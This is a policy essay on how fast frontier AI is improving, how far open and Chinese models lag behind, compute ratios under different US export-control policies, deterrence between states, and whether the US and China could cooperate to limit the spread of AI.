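A lag of a few months means more when progress is fast. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. The gap in ability is roughly

gap = lag in years × points gained per year.

| Lag | At 6 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
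|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 months | 3 | 7 | 14 |

Fourteen points is the difference between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026.

The last column shows what would happen if the pace of progress doubled again, as METR estimates it has inside Anthropic since October 2025. A small team reached that estimate after spending 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

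The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

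Public models do not clearly show the second acceleration. Epoch AI fits a single straight line to the best models from September 2024 to June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

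The lag could also grow. Suppose open models are three months behind and keep their present pace while the leader doubles its own. A year later, the open models would be where the leader would have been after nine months at its old pace. At double the pace, the leader would have reached that point after four and a half months, so the lag would be seven and a half months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, and blames export controls, China's still-developing chips and the crackdown on distillation. But developers who can study or distil the leader's models may speed up too.

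If AI is doing much of the research, having more chips could also lead to better models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
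2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company runs no more experiments than before, the amount of labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or 4- to 9-fold.
3. New discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the increase in labour may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the equal weighting in the second step is a simplification. If the estimate is roughly right, a company or state that can run more AI researchers will get better models sooner and can use them to do more research. A small group with one downloaded model cannot compete this way, but a rival state might be able to, and it would have strong reasons to try before the leader got too far ahead.

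Rapid progress also makes the spread of AI more dangerous, because small actors reach each new ability sooner. But it benefits the leading states first and most, so it tends to make rivalry between states the larger concern.

### Whether developers release their best models

If a company doesn't release its model in any form, outsiders can't download it, pay to use it or train their own models on its answers. They have to steal it, and governments are usually better at this than criminals. The less developers release, the more the contest is between a few companies and states.

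The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies have internal models stronger than any the public can use and run AI with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. Ord warned in 2025 that a company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. The European Union's threshold would not prevent this, because it triggers oversight only when a company puts a model on the European market.

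METR's assessment partly supports that warning. Outsiders needed unusual access to find the acceleration, and Anthropic said it removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore gives companies a reason to hide the evidence governments would need to judge how close those companies are to a dangerous ability.

Secrecy also makes rivals more suspicious. Both governments can test a model once a company publishes it, but if companies keep their best models private, a government has to rely on spies and rumours and may overestimate its rival's progress. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax have begun to delay releases, so Washington may soon face this problem as well as Beijing.

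Withholding a model usually only delays the spread of its abilities. It would matter more if withheld models improved so fast that open models fell steadily further behind.

### Whether defenders can use their head start

Toner thinks defenders with the newest model can in some cases protect themselves against attackers with an older one, but that this should be only one part of a wider plan. Some people argue that this defense always works, and that spread therefore matters less than it seems. But even when defenders have a better model, someone still has to install security updates on a hospital's old equipment.

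Preparing for biological threats takes even longer. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and vaccines against whole families of viruses. Governments could tighten the DNA checks within months, but a universal flu vaccine would probably take years. Toner is pessimistic about a period when several new dangers arrive together, along with economic upheaval and international crises.

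Rivalry can also stop defenders from using the time they have to prepare for attacks, as happened to Anthropic's foreign partners under the June order. A government that treats a model as a strategic asset is reluctant to let other countries' hospitals use it, even though attackers in those countries will soon have a similar model.

The conditions point in different directions for different uses. The judgements below are rough.

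| Use of AI | Copies needed | Effect on a small group if each copy needs 100 times more computing | Larger worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One break-in or exploit | one or a few | small | spread |
| Advice on a biological weapon | one | small | spread |
| Attacks on thousands of targets at once | hundreds or thousands | large | both |
| Automated AI research at the frontier | many thousands | decisive | rivalry |
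| Running much of an economy or army | millions | decisive | rivalry |

Good defences would make the first and third uses less harmful and leave rivalry as the main concern. Biological weapons are the hardest to defend against, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people and defenders need the most time to prepare.

### Whether computing power gives the United States a lasting lead

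In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, an essay from April 2025, Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. The essay argues that America's real advantage is in chips, which a comparison of the best models leaves out. Heim expected the United States to still own far more chips, and better ones, which would help it transform its economy and shape AI in the rest of the world.

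The prediction about models was premature. On Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model at the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2, was almost 9 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. As the difference in quality shrinks, Heim's argument about quantity matters more, because the country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough of its chips in one company to match the best American developer, not how many chips each country has. It estimates that at the end of 2025 the United States had 14.3 million AI accelerators and China had 4.6 million. These figures count chips regardless of speed, so they make China look stronger than the earlier estimates in H100-equivalents do.

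China can probably match a single frontier training run. Huawei's Horinger data centre could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five months if it used its chips as efficiently as an American site, but it would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less efficient. A leading developer also needs chips for experiments and for AI agents that do research, so if Cotra is right, one large site will not be enough to keep up. CSIS makes the better case about whether China can match a given model, and Heim is more convincing about how much either country can do with that model.

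Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power mattered. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion this year, while Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. But Brookings sees China pursuing a different approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* expects China to do best at applying AI, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. A country that uses AI well in its factories could gain more from each copy than a country with many more copies.

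The size of America's lead will also depend on policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips from large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
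| Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and no more H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls could more than triple the ratio in 2030 if Chinese factories struggle. If those factories do well, even strict controls would leave the ratio at 5 to 1, no better than under a looser policy with slow Chinese growth. Rhodium Group thinks US policy will most likely fall between the two.

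Enforcement will be difficult. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, almost nine times as much as Horinger.

### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to deal with both dangers in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their answer to rivalry is deterrence, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. Their answer to the spread of AI is the non-proliferation plan that Toner criticises.

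For deterrence to work, each side has to see what the other is doing and be able to stop it in time. Satellites can find the sites of very large training runs, which makes those runs vulnerable. Research by AI agents is harder to see because the agents can work in many data centres that also serve ordinary customers. METR's experience suggests that even invited experts have trouble measuring how fast a company is advancing. A government could easily strike too late or attack a project that was no threat.

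Toner notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend their measures against spread to preserve a lead over other great powers. The same measures can still have that effect. Toner thinks export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement but could more realistically limit who builds the largest clusters. Toner also doubts that control features in chips would stop terrorists but thinks they might help the United States and China check compliance with an agreement. If such measures work better against states than against terrorists, other states have reason to doubt their stated purpose.

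### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society more resilient instead of trying to restrict who has powerful AI. They think restrictions become very hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and that a single leak can defeat them. Restrictions also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so one failure or one stolen model does more damage. They prefer many overlapping defences, such as better computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

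Toner, by contrast, accepts delays in publishing models as a way to gain time. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suits hacking well, because most attacks still use familiar weaknesses and victims can usually recover. It is less convincing for a biological attack that could kill millions. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out the work, and that governments can add defences at those points. That is true of the attacks people have attempted so far, but it does not show how much help a far better model would give an attacker.

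Resilience does less to reduce rivalry between states. Secure hospitals will not reassure a government that expects its rival to automate AI research first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully, which would give a slower state time to catch up. METR's estimate counts against this view, since AI companies seem to be adopting their own models very quickly. But the estimate covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and armies and ministries may change much more slowly.

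### Whether fear of spread could bring the two powers together

The United States and China might cooperate to limit the spread of AI because it threatens both of them. Neither wants terrorists to have a model that can design a pathogen, and both have power grids that criminals could attack. The United States and the Soviet Union were further apart in ideology and traded far less with each other, yet they supported treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and against biological weapons in 1972. Relations between the United States and China have also survived severe strain. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent envoys to China to keep the two governments talking.

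Such agreements have also had limits. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention. The nuclear treaty slowed the spread of bombs to other countries while both superpowers went on building more. An agreement on AI could likewise keep dangerous models from small groups without slowing the race between rival states.

Timing may be the larger obstacle, because governments usually act after they have seen a danger, and they may have only a few months before open models catch up with closed ones. Cheap open models also give Beijing influence abroad. To restrict them, it would have to decide that the threat to China itself outweighed that influence. Its draft export controls on hacking tools suggest that it already thinks so for some abilities.

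Such an agreement would be easier to reach on biological weapons than on hacking. Both armies want to be able to hack, but neither army has an obvious need for a public model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. A government is also unlikely to describe its best hacking tools to a rival.

### How racing and spread make each other worse

Competition gives companies reasons to release models early, and measures meant to win the race can do the same. American chip controls slow China's use of AI at scale, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to publish their models' weights and let foreign hosts supply the chips. Publishing the weights makes capable models available to everyone.

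Racing also makes theft more likely. Each improvement makes a leading company's weights more valuable to a rival state, while strict security slows the company's own researchers. A lead gained by hurrying may not last because, according to Astral Codex Ten, each country quickly learns or steals most of the other's advances. Once several organisations hold a stolen model, one of them may leak it.

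Measures against the spread of AI can look like a bid for dominance. After the June order, other countries could reasonably conclude that the United States might cut them off again. Chip controls intended to keep AI from hostile armies also keep it from Chinese hospitals and universities. China has responded by trying to do without American chips, which will leave the United States with less control in the long run.

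The latest American debate has the same difficulty. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if it slows China's too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see AI that improves itself as another step in normal development, and argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance faster. American controls will look much the same to Beijing whether Washington wants time for safety or a permanent lead. The United States could make a safety purpose more credible by offering to limit its own companies at the same time, in a way that China could check.
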